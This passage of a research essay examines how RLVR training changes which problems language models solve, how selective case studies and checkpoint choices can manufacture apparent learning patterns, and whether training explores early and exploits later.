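8 × 0.36/(1 + 7 × 0.36) = 0.82

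The square root of 0.82 is about 0.9, but the correlation between two single runs is much lower. For pairs of trained models from different families, the median correlation was 0.50 with the DeepSeek model and 0.33 with the Qwen model.

Some of this agreement could be artificial, because each run's gain is measured from the same estimate of the starting solve rate. If that estimate is too low for a problem, the problem appears to gain more in every run. When Duan used separate estimates, the shared portions fell only slightly, to 24 and 35 per cent, so most of the agreement is real.

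Runs that use the same recipe may agree more closely. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on different sets of tasks and compared the profiles of 256 tasks the sets shared. The profiles had an agreement score of 0.776, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, since a task the model already solves almost every time will probably look the same in any run.

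The agreement that Duan found mostly disappeared between the two starting models. On 152 problems that both could solve at least occasionally, their average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. Each average was reliable, so noise can't explain the low correlation. The problems that improve seem to depend on the starting model. Similarly, in Zeng and colleagues' comparison of ten base models, the habits that changed depended on the base model.

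These results explain how a case study can replicate without its problem being representative. They also show that the variance formula needs a further term for the part of a problem's gain that is specific to the run, divided by nR. Take the Qwen model and set the total variance of a single problem's gain within one run to 1. Ignoring differences in the runs' average gains, following one problem through R runs leaves an error variance of:

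0.36 + (0.57 + 0.07)/R

With eight runs, this is 0.44, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.36. Ten random problems in one run would reduce it to 0.10. Repeating the run makes the researcher more certain about the chosen problem, but other problems can still behave differently.

Differences in the average gain between runs add to this error. Across the ten versions of the Qwen model, the average gain on these problems ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Following more problems in a single run would not show whether its average gain was high or low compared with other runs.

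Choosing a problem that looks typical wouldn't help much either. For the DeepSeek model, Duan had a language model label each problem's topic, number of solution steps, need for a key insight and other features. Together, these labels explained only 2 per cent of the predictable variation in gains. The best signals available before training, such as a larger model's solve rate, explained 30 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 24 per cent for the Qwen model. The gains of an existing trained version of the same model were a better predictor, but they were little help in predicting gains for a different starting model.

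These results come from small models and competition problems that they rarely solved, so the shares could be quite different for larger models or easier problems. The shares also depend on what kind of improvement is measured. The Qwen model often failed to finish with a final answer in the required format, and training corrected this. Duan's main analysis left out the problems where these failures were most common. Including them raised the shared portion of the variance from 36 to 87 per cent. A case study of one of these problems would probably replicate very well in another run, but much of the improvement would be in finishing and formatting the answer.

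## How choosing the problem and the checkpoints can create the pattern

Learning curves differ so much between problems that choosing a problem largely means choosing a curve. Before a reader sees four transcripts, someone has picked a benchmark, a problem, the checkpoints and one answer from each, labelled the change between them, and decided the example was worth publishing. Clear examples are easier to explain than muddled ones, so each choice can favour the expected pattern even when everyone involved is honest. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning a pattern that comes from how people chose the cases.

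### Clean examples from a model that isn't learning

If a model has a one-half chance of solving a problem at every checkpoint, its answers across four checkpoints have a 3/16 chance of switching cleanly from wrong to right. Such a switch would be mildly surprising for a problem chosen in advance. But if the model has the same solve rate on all 500 problems of a benchmark and answers each once per checkpoint, about 94 will show a clean switch, and a researcher can pick the one with the most readable reasoning.

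The same data will contain about 94 clean switches from right to wrong, and about 250 problems whose results go back and forth. Anyone who saw the full results would realise that nothing had happened, since about half the answers are right at every checkpoint.

Sampling more answers doesn't help if the researcher still prints only one per checkpoint. With eight answers at each checkpoint, about 492 of the 500 problems will have at least one wrong answer at the first checkpoint and at least one right answer at each of the other three, so the researcher could use almost any problem to illustrate learning. The researcher could select answers this way without intending to create the pattern, because a wrong early answer and a right late one make a clearer example.

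Counting all eight answers removes that freedom, but choosing the problem with the largest rise still misleads. Between the first and last checkpoints, about five of the 500 problems would appear to gain at least five correct answers out of eight, for example by going from one to six. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one problem would gain six or more. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect in leaderboards, where sorting models by score favours lucky models as well as able ones, even when the models are fixed and take an uncontaminated test only once.

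### Unsolved, then solved

Even a problem that the early checkpoint failed eight times in a row can look solved later without any learning. If the model's chance of solving a problem stays at 0.1, all eight answers will be wrong 43 per cent of the time. If the same model then writes eight new answers, at least one will be correct 57 per cent of the time. So out of 1,000 such problems, about 430 would look unsolved at first, and about 245 of those would look solved later.

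This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme measurement to look less extreme when measured again. The 430 problems have a measured solve rate of 0 because their first eight answers all happened to be wrong. The second set of answers is no more likely than usual to be wrong, so the average returns to 10 per cent.

When problems differ in difficulty, low scores return only part of the way to the overall average. Suppose half the problems have a constant solve rate of 2 per cent and half have 30 per cent, for an average of 16 per cent. The problems with no success in eight answers are mostly hard ones, and as a group they have a true average solve rate of 3.8 per cent. With eight new answers to each, the group's average would rise from 0 to about 3.8 per cent, and about a fifth of the problems would have their first success.

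Regression to the mean can also look like forgetting. If a model's solve rate on a problem stays at 0.9, the model has a 43 per cent chance of answering correctly eight times out of eight, and then a 57 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next eight attempts.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing an unchanged model repeatedly. Qwen3-8B wrote 128 answers to each of 60 AIME problems and never solved 25 of them. When the same model was tested again, it solved seven of the 25, each once in 128 attempts. The paper also compared 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 110 ordered pairs. On average, 17.6 per cent of the problems unsolved in the first evaluation of a pair were solved in the second, and the highest figure was 36.4 per cent.

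Several trained models did no better than an unchanged model. After the model learned from its own answers, selected by majority vote, it solved 16.7 to 36.4 per cent of the previously unsolved problems, depending on the seed. After learning from a stronger model's answers, it solved 54.5 to 66.7 per cent, well above the range for an unchanged model. Without the repeated tests, all of these results would have looked like new abilities.

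### How many new abilities survive a second look

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) tested this directly on 20 released models trained with RLVR. Each trained model and the model it started from wrote eight answers to each of 300 physics problems. Yang counts a problem as unsolved by a model if the model finishes all eight answers within a token limit and gets every one wrong. The requirement to finish excludes problems that a model may have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

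Reach is then the trained model's score on problems the starting model left unsolved, minus the reverse:

reach = (1/n) × [Σ p_trained(q) over U − Σ p_start(q) over U′]

Here n is the number of problems, p is the measured solve rate on problem q, U is the set of problems the starting model did not solve, and U′ is the set the trained model did not solve. Yang calls the second sum the mirror. If neither model had a real advantage, lucky successes would add about equally to both sums, so reach would be close to zero.

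When 18 of the trained models were compared with their starting models at a limit of about 16,000 tokens, there were 128 cases in which only the trained model solved a problem and 153 in which only the starting model did. A researcher could therefore have filled a paper with examples of new abilities or of lost ones. At the token limits used in training, reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

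Yang then checked 144 of the trained models' wins in physics. Each win pairs one trained model with one problem, so the same problem can appear several times. For 121 of the wins, the starting model wrote 56 more answers to the problem. If it still failed, both models wrote new answers for a language model to read. The table shows the results for these 121 wins.

| Result of the check | Wins |
|---|---:|
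| Starting model solved the problem in 56 more answers | 87 |
| No longer a win when both models answered again | 22 |
| Answers differed only in form, such as the unit used | 9 |
| Starting model was wrong in substance every time | 3 |

Yang checked the other 23 wins by reading the existing answers, without sampling new ones, and two held up. That makes five out of 144, or 3.5 per cent.

The 87 early failures are roughly what chance would produce if the starting models had solve rates of about 2 per cent on these problems. At that rate, a model would get all eight answers wrong 85 per cent of the time, but would get at least one of 56 more answers right 68 per cent of the time.

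The 3.5 per cent only concerns whether the starting model could solve the problem at all, so a rise in solve rate from 2 to 60 per cent would not count. It is therefore not the share of the improvement that was real. In 18 of the 121 wins, the trained model had solved the problem in at least four of its eight attempts. The starting model eventually solved 12 of those 18 problems, but the trained model was probably still much more reliable on them. Across the 20 models, most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and from being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve.

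The choice of problems also limited what the test could find. Yang's main physics set contains only problems that another untrained model sometimes solved, and physics made up little of the training data for most of the trained models. On 671 other physics problems, most harder, the trained models had 448 wins and the starting models 289. When the models wrote 24 more answers to most of these problems, 162 of the trained models' wins held up, compared with 70 of the starting models'. Chance would not normally produce such a large difference, so some of the new abilities on these other problems are probably real.

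Results can also be very different on other tasks. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model did not. Luck alone would not produce this difference. But the gap between the models narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more attempts.

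### What the benchmark can show

The choice of benchmark can make gains or losses easier to find, even before anyone chooses a problem. A model can lose the ability to solve only those problems it already solves, so gains have to come from the rest. Xu and colleagues therefore used MATH-500, where Qwen3-8B already did well, mainly to look for losses. AIME was better for finding gains, since the model solved only eight of its 60 problems reliably enough for them to count as possible losses.

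To make losses easier to detect, Xu and colleagues also selected 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time. In one run, they trained the model on its own correct answers, and its average accuracy on this set rose by 5.6 points. Yet 106 problems went from solved to unsolved, while repeated tests of an unchanged model typically gave only about eight such changes. The losses were therefore mostly real, but they warn that the count is not a forgetting rate for ordinary problems. An example from this set could show that forgetting happens but give a poor idea of how often.

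### Four checkpoints out of twenty

There are 4,845 ways to choose four checkpoints from twenty, or 153 if the first and last are always included. If a model always has a one-half chance of solving a problem and answers it once at each of the twenty checkpoints, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that some four of its answers, taken in order, are wrong, right, right, right.

Researchers usually look at a plot, notice where the behaviour seems to change, and choose checkpoints on either side, instead of searching through all the combinations of problem and checkpoints. The resulting example shows a sharp transition because they looked for one when choosing the checkpoints.

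Fengzhou Li's *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a small study for a Stanford course, shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Li trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model trained on three-number puzzles for 50 steps before four-number puzzles were added. At step 69, it failed to give an answer in 22 per cent of attempts, often because it kept trying combinations until it ran out of tokens. At step 100, it failed to give an answer in 2.9 per cent.

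Before reinforcement learning, the model's rate was about 12 per cent. Comparing this with the rate at step 69 suggests that training made the model search for too long. The change from step 69 to step 100 suggests that the model learned to stop. A comparison of only the first and last models would miss the spike.

The step-69 checkpoint survived only because of a crash, and the final model seems to come from a rerun. If so, nobody observed the spike and the recovery in the same run. The test also used only 50 puzzles and one seed. In the conclusion, Li credits the easy-to-hard schedule with a 9-point gain and says the model answered less often but more accurately. The final results show a gain of only 3.2 points and few missing answers, so the conclusion may still describe the earlier checkpoint.

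Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide gains that don't last. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model failed in 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable by the second pass through the training data but were unsolved again by the twentieth. Comparing only the start and end would show no change on these problems. But some of these reversals could be noise, because a problem with a constant solve rate of 1 in 256 has about a 9 per cent chance of looking unsolved, then solved, then unsolved again.

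Adding checkpoints also makes it more likely that a change will appear by chance. When Xu and colleagues evaluated an unchanged model four times instead of twice, the number of problems it seemed to have learned rose from 4 to a median of 10. Li and colleagues' temporal forgetting scores have a similar weakness, because adding a checkpoint can raise the share of problems solved at some point in training but never lower it.

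Choosing the last checkpoint isn't neutral either. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint across 36 combinations of model, training data and benchmark. Taking the last one was best or tied for best in only seven. But the highest-scoring checkpoint is likely to be one whose score was raised by noise. If 20 checkpoints have the same true score and the measurements have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average.

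Political scientists have studied the same problem in historical cases. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) discusses a study by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that competing groups in Chile would eventually learn that pushing up prices was futile. Hirschman's data ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen from 33 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of lasting improvement. A training run that stops soon after a behaviour disappears can mislead in the same way.

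### Naming the behaviour afterwards

Researchers can also decide what counts as the expected pattern after they have seen the answers. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this can produce false findings even when a researcher runs only one analysis, never searches for a good result, and has the hypothesis from the start. The problem arises when different data would have led the researcher to a different analysis that seemed just as reasonable.

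One of their examples is a well-known experiment on extrasensory perception. The researcher could have attributed better performance in the second half to learning, or better performance in the first half to fatigue. Someone interpreting transcripts has similar freedom. They could say the model has learned to exploit if late answers use fewer methods, or that it has learned to reconsider if they use more. Either result would fit the broad idea that training improves reasoning.

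With 500 problems, 20 checkpoints and eight answers to each problem at each checkpoint, there are nearly 10 billion ways to choose one problem and display four transcripts, each from a different checkpoint. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists further choices, including the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the measure, and points out that the options multiply.

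*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) tested how much such choices mattered in one published software study. It ran all 3,072 combinations of reasonable options for nine analysis decisions, and only six reproduced the original findings. The findings depended heavily on the original choices, though they could still be right, since some combinations may be better than others.

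A correction for noise can also depend on the data in this way. In the first repeated test by Xu and colleagues, each of the seven apparent gains came from a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers would have removed all seven, but the rule's apparent error rate of zero would have come from fitting it to the noise in that one comparison. Across all 110 comparisons, 5.8 per cent of the unsolved problems still counted as newly solved under this rule.

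The last choice is whether to publish. If 32 teams each followed one problem with a constant solve rate of one half, about six would see a clean switch from wrong to right. If only those six published, readers would see six independent teams agree and have no way of knowing about the other 26.

### Illustrating a trend or inferring one

Researchers who have already measured a trend across many problems can still choose a clear example to show readers what it looks like. In *Parallel-R1*, for instance, Zheng and colleagues measured a shift in the average position of parallel blocks, and that result doesn't depend on their two transcripts. But the conclusion about new capabilities in *Lean4AgenticRL* relies on the regex-chess attempts themselves, so a different task could have led to a different conclusion.

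An example chosen for clarity can exaggerate a real trend. The average solve rate in the GSM8K study rose by 14 percentage points, but a problem that went from no correct answers to all correct answers would illustrate the rise more clearly. Readers who remember that problem may think training usually produces changes that large.

Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to explain that outcome. Geddes examined the claim that controlling workers and unions helped developing countries to grow. Researchers had based this claim on a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, where governments restricted labour. Geddes found almost no relationship between restricting labour and growth across a much larger group of developing countries, because slow-growing countries restricted labour just as often.

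The same mistake is easy to make with transcripts. If every published example of a model settling on one method involves a problem with a short solution, the short solution may seem to be the cause. To find out, researchers would also need to check whether the problems where the model did not settle on one method had short solutions too. Geddes still considers cases chosen by outcome ideal for studying how something happens and for developing hypotheses, but not for testing them. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on qualitative research, adds that selection bias should concern even researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their cases.

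Drawing the problem at random would remove the researcher's preference, but *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) warns that very small random samples can also be seriously misleading. A single task drawn at random from Zhou and colleagues' study probably would have been seriously misleading.

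## Does training explore early and exploit later?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 follow whole sets of problems through training, which avoids the risks of a tiny sample. They allow a direct test of whether the policy explores early and exploits later.

### Why reward favours common approaches

The second half of the claim has a sound basis in how the updates work. Suppose a model uses approach b to a problem with probability q_b, and succeeds with it at a rate μ_b. The model computes a score for each approach and converts the scores into probabilities. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, show with a simplified model that reinforcement learning changes the score of approach b, on average, in proportion to:

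q_b (μ_b − μ̄)

Here μ̄ is the average success rate over all the model's answers. Approaches that succeed more often than average become more common, and the others become less common. The factor q_b appears because the model learns only from the answers it samples, so common approaches receive more of the updates.

This training method favours common approaches even when rare ones are just as good. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers use approach A and 20 per cent use approach B, both of which always succeed, and the other 20 per cent are wrong. The average success rate is 0.8, so both approaches beat it by 0.2. Each approach's score rises by that margin times its share of answers, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 units for A but only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. If training continues until 1 per cent of answers are wrong, A will account for about 90 per cent and B for about 9 per cent. The solve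 rate will have risen from 80 to 99 per cent, but B's share will have fallen by more than half even though B never fails.

Very rare approaches have a further disadvantage. If the model uses an approach in 1 per cent of its answers, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers will include it. In the other groups, only other approaches can be rewarded.

The formula therefore predicts that a model with several good approaches will often come to rely on one, but not that it will first use a wider range of approaches.

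### Counting every solution

Zhou and Li measured the narrowing with the number puzzle Countdown. A program can list every valid solution to a Countdown problem, so they could count the solutions a model never found as well as the ones it did. They wrote a second program to check the lists, and the two programs agreed on all 500 problems tested.

They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward, and saved eleven checkpoints between steps 25 and 275. They then sampled 320 answers from the base model and each checkpoint to each of 150 problems outside the training data, for a total of 576,000 answers.

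They also grouped the solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the operation applied to it. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the opening "4 ×" leads to both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A coarser grouping uses only the first operation. The last two columns of the table show what share of all valid solutions and of all valid first operations appeared among the 320 answers.

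| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Solutions found | First operations found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% | 17.8% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 18.9% | 35.4% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% | 53.8% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 48.2% | 28.3% | 50.2% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 15.2% | 36.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% | 25.3% |

After step 50, the share of first operations fell at every one of the nine remaining checkpoints, so the decline doesn't depend on which of them a researcher picks. Pass@1 peaked at step 150, but the variety of solutions kept falling for another 75 steps or so. (Zhou and Li's text describes a more than fiftyfold rise in pass@1 after step 50, but their table shows less than a sixfold one.)

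The rise in variety before step 50 probably has little to do with exploration, although it means that the whole run broadened and then narrowed, as claimed. Fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, and it averaged about one correct answer for every three problems, with 320 attempts at each. By step 50, the model averaged about 16 correct answers per problem. Learning the format would have revealed solutions that the base model could already work out, so Zhou and Li use step 50 as their baseline.

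### Could lost problems explain the decline?

The average share of solutions found would also fall if the model stopped solving some problems. At step 50, the model solved 91 of the 150 problems at least once. At step 275, it still solved 58 of those but not the other 33, and it solved no new ones.

Zhou and Li therefore looked at the 58 problems separately. Later in training, the solve rate on these had risen from 11.7 to 73.7 per cent, while the share of different solutions found had fallen from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent. Lost problems can't explain this fall in the number of different solutions.

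They then sampled up to 2,048 answers to each of the 33 lost problems at step 275, and none were correct. When they did the same with 33 of the problems that the model still solved, it solved every one within 64 attempts. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the losses, because after 2,048 failures a problem's solve rate is very unlikely to be above about 0.15 per cent.

It is less clear what the model had lost. In the original 320 attempts at each of the 33 problems, the late model never produced an answer the checker could read. It may no longer have found the right approach, or it may have kept searching until it reached the test's limit of 256 tokens, a quarter of the training limit. Zhou and Li acknowledge that these cases include both kinds of failure, and base their conclusion about variety on the other 58 problems.

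All of this comes from one PPO run, but the result was similar in a public series of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct checkpoints trained with GRPO. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 on 135 problems rose from 12.1 to 42.9 per cent, while the share of solutions found fell from 46.7 to 26.8 per cent. In a separate test of all eight checkpoints on 300 problems, the share of openings began to fall immediately, but the share of solutions rose slightly until step 100. The step at which narrowing appears to begin therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures is used.

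### Approaches the model can still use but no longer tries

A model could lose variety because it no longer starts certain solutions, or because it can no longer finish them. Zhou and Li tested which was true by starting the answer for the model, with words such as "Let me try: 4 *", and letting it finish.

Without this help, the step-275 model completed a solution with the chosen opening in 1.8 per cent of attempts. With it, the rate was 21.2 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for the step-50 model given the same help. The model could still carry out some approaches that it had stopped choosing. It had used 28 openings in at least 5 per cent of its answers at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275. Given one of these openings, the step-275 model completed a valid solution 52.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the step-50 model.

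This wasn't true of every unused opening. Across a broader set of 276 openings that the late model never chose, it completed only 8.7 per cent of its attempts. The model may never have used many of these openings much.

Zhou and Li also measured how training changed the probability of valid solutions written by their program. Log-probability fell 16 times as much per token in the opening as in the rest of the solution. Because openings are short, they accounted for about 74 per cent of the total drop, which is less than Zhou and Li suggest when they write that probability drains "almost entirely at the entrance".

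A transcript from late in training is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do. Even if the step-800 model in the invented case always starts with the recursion, it may still be able to count the subsets by size when someone begins the solution that way for it.

### A theory that reverses the order

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training exploits first and explores later. The argument starts from a formula for the average change in an action's score, which can be rearranged into the one above, with the action's reward in place of its success rate.

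They illustrate it with three actions. The first is common and earns some reward, the second is rare but earns more, and the third is common and earns nothing. For example, the rewards might be 0.5, 1 and 0, and the starting probabilities 50, 2 and 48 per cent. The average reward is then 0.27. The first action's score rises by 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115 units, while the second's rises by only 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.015. At this stage, training mostly shifts probability from the third action to the first.

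Now suppose the adequate action has reached 97 per cent, with 2 per cent for the better action and 1 per cent for the worthless one. The average reward is 0.505, slightly more than the adequate action earns, so its score begins to fall. The better action's score is still rising, and it eventually takes over if training continues, though this can take a very long time. Once the adequate action dominates, a better action that is ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many updates to take over.

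Yao and colleagues call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration. They suggest that some studies stop training during the first stage, and that this partly explains why findings differ on whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's abilities.

The theory depends on several simplifications:

- Each answer is a single token, whereas a real answer can contain thousands.
- The analysis leaves out clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model, and the penalty for drifting away from a reference model.
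- Correct actions earn different rewards, although the checker in RLVR gives every correct answer a 1. Yao and colleagues justify this by noting that the training algorithm weights answers differently.

The last assumption matters most. If the common and rare actions both earn 1, the average reward approaches 1 as the common action takes over. The rare action then has almost no advantage, and the second stage never happens. A more natural reason for unequal rewards is that some approaches succeed more often. On the subset problem, for example, listing the subsets might give the right answer half the time and the recursion 95 per cent of the time. The formula would then predict a switch to the recursion, if the model sometimes used it.

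The same formula can therefore lead the policy to stay concentrated on one approach or to switch late to another. Even after a late switch, the policy would narrow again once the better approach dominated.

Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems. With standard GRPO, token entropy on the test problems fell sharply and did not recover. Entropy fell and then rose with GSPO, a related algorithm that weights whole answers instead of tokens, and with versions of both algorithms that learned only from below-average answers. The rise is consistent with a second stage, but it doesn't show that rare, better approaches replaced common ones. The Countdown run showed no second stage. The share of solutions found was 11.3, 11.0 and 11.1 per cent at its last three checkpoints.

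### Problems gained early and lost later

The set of problems that a model can solve at all may also expand and shrink. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tested this on 976 problems from three mathematics benchmarks while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 passes through its training data. The base model failed 265 of the problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the model solved 70 of these at least once, but after 20 passes it solved only 38. By then, it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

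An unchanged model would gain and lose about equally many problems, so the overall loss by the end must be largely real.

The early gains are less certain. Of the 70 problems, 43 had only one correct answer in 256 attempts. Only three had at least five, the threshold at which the paper's test makes luck an unlikely explanation for a single problem. The paper also points out that the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but a problem with a constant solve rate of 1 in 256 could easily show the same pattern by chance.

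This pattern may arise because training continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets one of eight training attempts right, its estimated solve rate is 12.5 per cent, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. More training on that problem can improve pass@1 but hardly pass@256, and it can concentrate the policy in ways that harm performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

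In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. These updates have no correct answers to reinforce, so they can only make the sampled wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for all other answers. The variants in Yao and colleagues' study that learned only from below-average answers work in a similar way. So whether a run narrows the model's range of answers depends partly on which answers the model learns from, as well as on how long the run lasts.

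### When the usual method stops working

A late change of strategy is more likely when the model's usual method can't earn a reward. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, created this situation with an artificial task. They made up rules for replacing short strings of letters with single letters, and trained a small model from scratch to apply one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward only if it reduced a long string to the correct letter.

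Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so the model needed valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model could go from "bae" to "a" without writing "bc". Because the rules were known, the researchers could check every step and tell valid shortcuts from invalid ones.

Training first exploited known steps, then explored shortcuts, and then exploited those shortcuts. At first, it mainly strengthened the single-rule steps the model already knew. Shortcuts that combined a sequence of rules began to rise around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. The model discovered new shortcuts at the highest rate around iteration 10,000, and by the end it mostly reused ones it had already found. These learning curves are averages over three seeds. A study that stopped at iteration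 4,000 would have covered only the first phase.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but afterward it solved some within 16 attempts. Useful shortcuts never appeared reliably when the pretraining data contained few runs of consecutive reductions, even if it had as many reductions in total as a version that did produce them.

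Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first trained the model to remove one gate at a time, then applied GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one gate at a time. The model before GRPO rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. Both experiments used a length limit that made the original method fail. On ordinary benchmarks, the original method often still works, so there may be much less pressure to find a new one.

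### Easy and hard problems at the same training step

A single training run can exploit known answers to some problems while discovering new answers to others. Shen, Li and colleagues showed this with chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with GRPO. For each position in the test puzzles, they estimated the model's probability of choosing each legal move by averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning.

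They then compared these probabilities before and during reinforcement learning, and looked for three kinds of change:

- The correct move was already among the model's top three, and training made it more probable.
- The correct move had a probability below 5 per cent, and training brought it into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, and training strengthened the wrong move that the model preferred.

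The first kind dominated on easy puzzles. The other two were both more common on harder puzzles, where the same training uncovered good moves in some positions and entrenched bad ones in others. This follows partly from the definitions, because a correct move already in the top three can't be discovered. Still, a single label such as "exploitation" describes the easy puzzles much better than the hard ones.

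Shen and colleagues also tested whether training simply sharpened all the model's existing preferences by the same factor. Preferences did become sharper on average, but this explanation fitted the data only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied greatly between positions.

Exploration within an answer increased in the two runs examined closely. As training went on, the models considered more alternative moves in their written reasoning, though they didn't look further ahead. A reader of those transcripts could reasonably conclude that the models were exploring more, even though their choice of move had become more concentrated.

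### The starting model

A model that starts from a low level has more room to expand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Applying it directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. At the checkpoint taken after only 4 billion tokens, for example, it raised pass@1 from about 2 to about 18 per cent. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, that training raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

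They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a base model can do, and that the sharpening reported elsewhere comes from the earlier imitation stage. But from about 10 billion tokens onwards, the two routes ended at similar levels of pass@32. Direct reinforcement learning rose to that level from below, while the imitation route reached it earlier and then fell slightly. This difference in direction doesn't mean that the direct route produced a broader model.

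The tests also used no k above 32, and a higher pass@32 doesn't necessarily mean more varied approaches. Some seeds failed to improve when reinforcement learning began from checkpoints with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, and Bansal and colleagues excluded these runs from the reported results.

Other studies found that models also sharpen without an imitation stage. The Countdown run started from a base model and narrowed after step 50. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also a base model, and it lost far more problems than it gained. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning and no imitation stage. Zhou and Li compared these models before and after training by measuring how much the first calculation varied across 64 answers to each problem. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter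 model and 41 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter one.

By contrast, Olmo 3 kept most of its variety even though it went through imitation first. Its entropy on the same measure was 1.19 after imitation, 1.27 after learning from pairs of answers, and 1.14 after RLVR, while pass@1 rose from 45 to 61 per cent. These models differ in their data and training methods as well as their stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference preserved the variety. It does show that whether a model goes through imitation doesn't by itself determine whether it keeps its variety.

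Whether the Countdown run counts as expansion or sharpening also depends on the checkpoint where the comparison starts. Pass@64 rose from 7.6 per cent in the base model to 50.0 per cent at step 50, then fell to 37.6 per cent by step 275. Bansal and colleagues would call the change from the base model to step 275 expansion and the change from step 50 to step 275 sharpening, and both descriptions are accurate.

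### No single order

The table compares the main results.

| Task | Starting point | Training length | Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Base model | 275 steps | Valid solutions found | Rose to step 50, then fell |
| Simulation with three actions | Better action is rare | Past the point where the common action dominates | Probability of each action | Adequate action rose first, better one later |
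| Advanced mathematics | Base model | 140 steps (20 passes) | Problems solved in 256 attempts | Early gains, then larger losses |
| Symbol rewriting | Model that knows single steps | More than 12,500 iterations | Kinds of step used | Known steps, then new shortcuts, then reuse |
| Chess puzzles | Model trained by imitation | Up to 750 steps | Probability of the correct move | Depended on difficulty |
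| School mathematics | Base model or model trained by imitation | Until performance levelled off | Pass@32 | Rose from the base model, slipped after imitation |

The training lengths aren't directly comparable, because an iteration on a small artificial model and a step on a 7-billion-parameter one involve very different amounts of data and learning. The measures also track different things, so a rise in pass@32 on school mathematics doesn't contradict the loss of variety in Countdown.

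Models therefore don't always explore early and exploit later. The evidence for later exploitation is stronger than the evidence for early exploration. In several Qwen models trained on mathematics or Countdown, the variety of correct answers fell while accuracy rose, and the update rule explains why. But a large loss of variety isn't inevitable, as Olmo 3 shows.

The evidence that training explores early is much weaker than the evidence that it exploits later. The clearest early broadening was in Countdown, and it happened while the model was learning to give answers in a readable format. The early gains in advanced mathematics rest mostly on single correct answers. In the symbol-rewriting task, where researchers could check every step, the model exploited what it knew before it discovered anything new.

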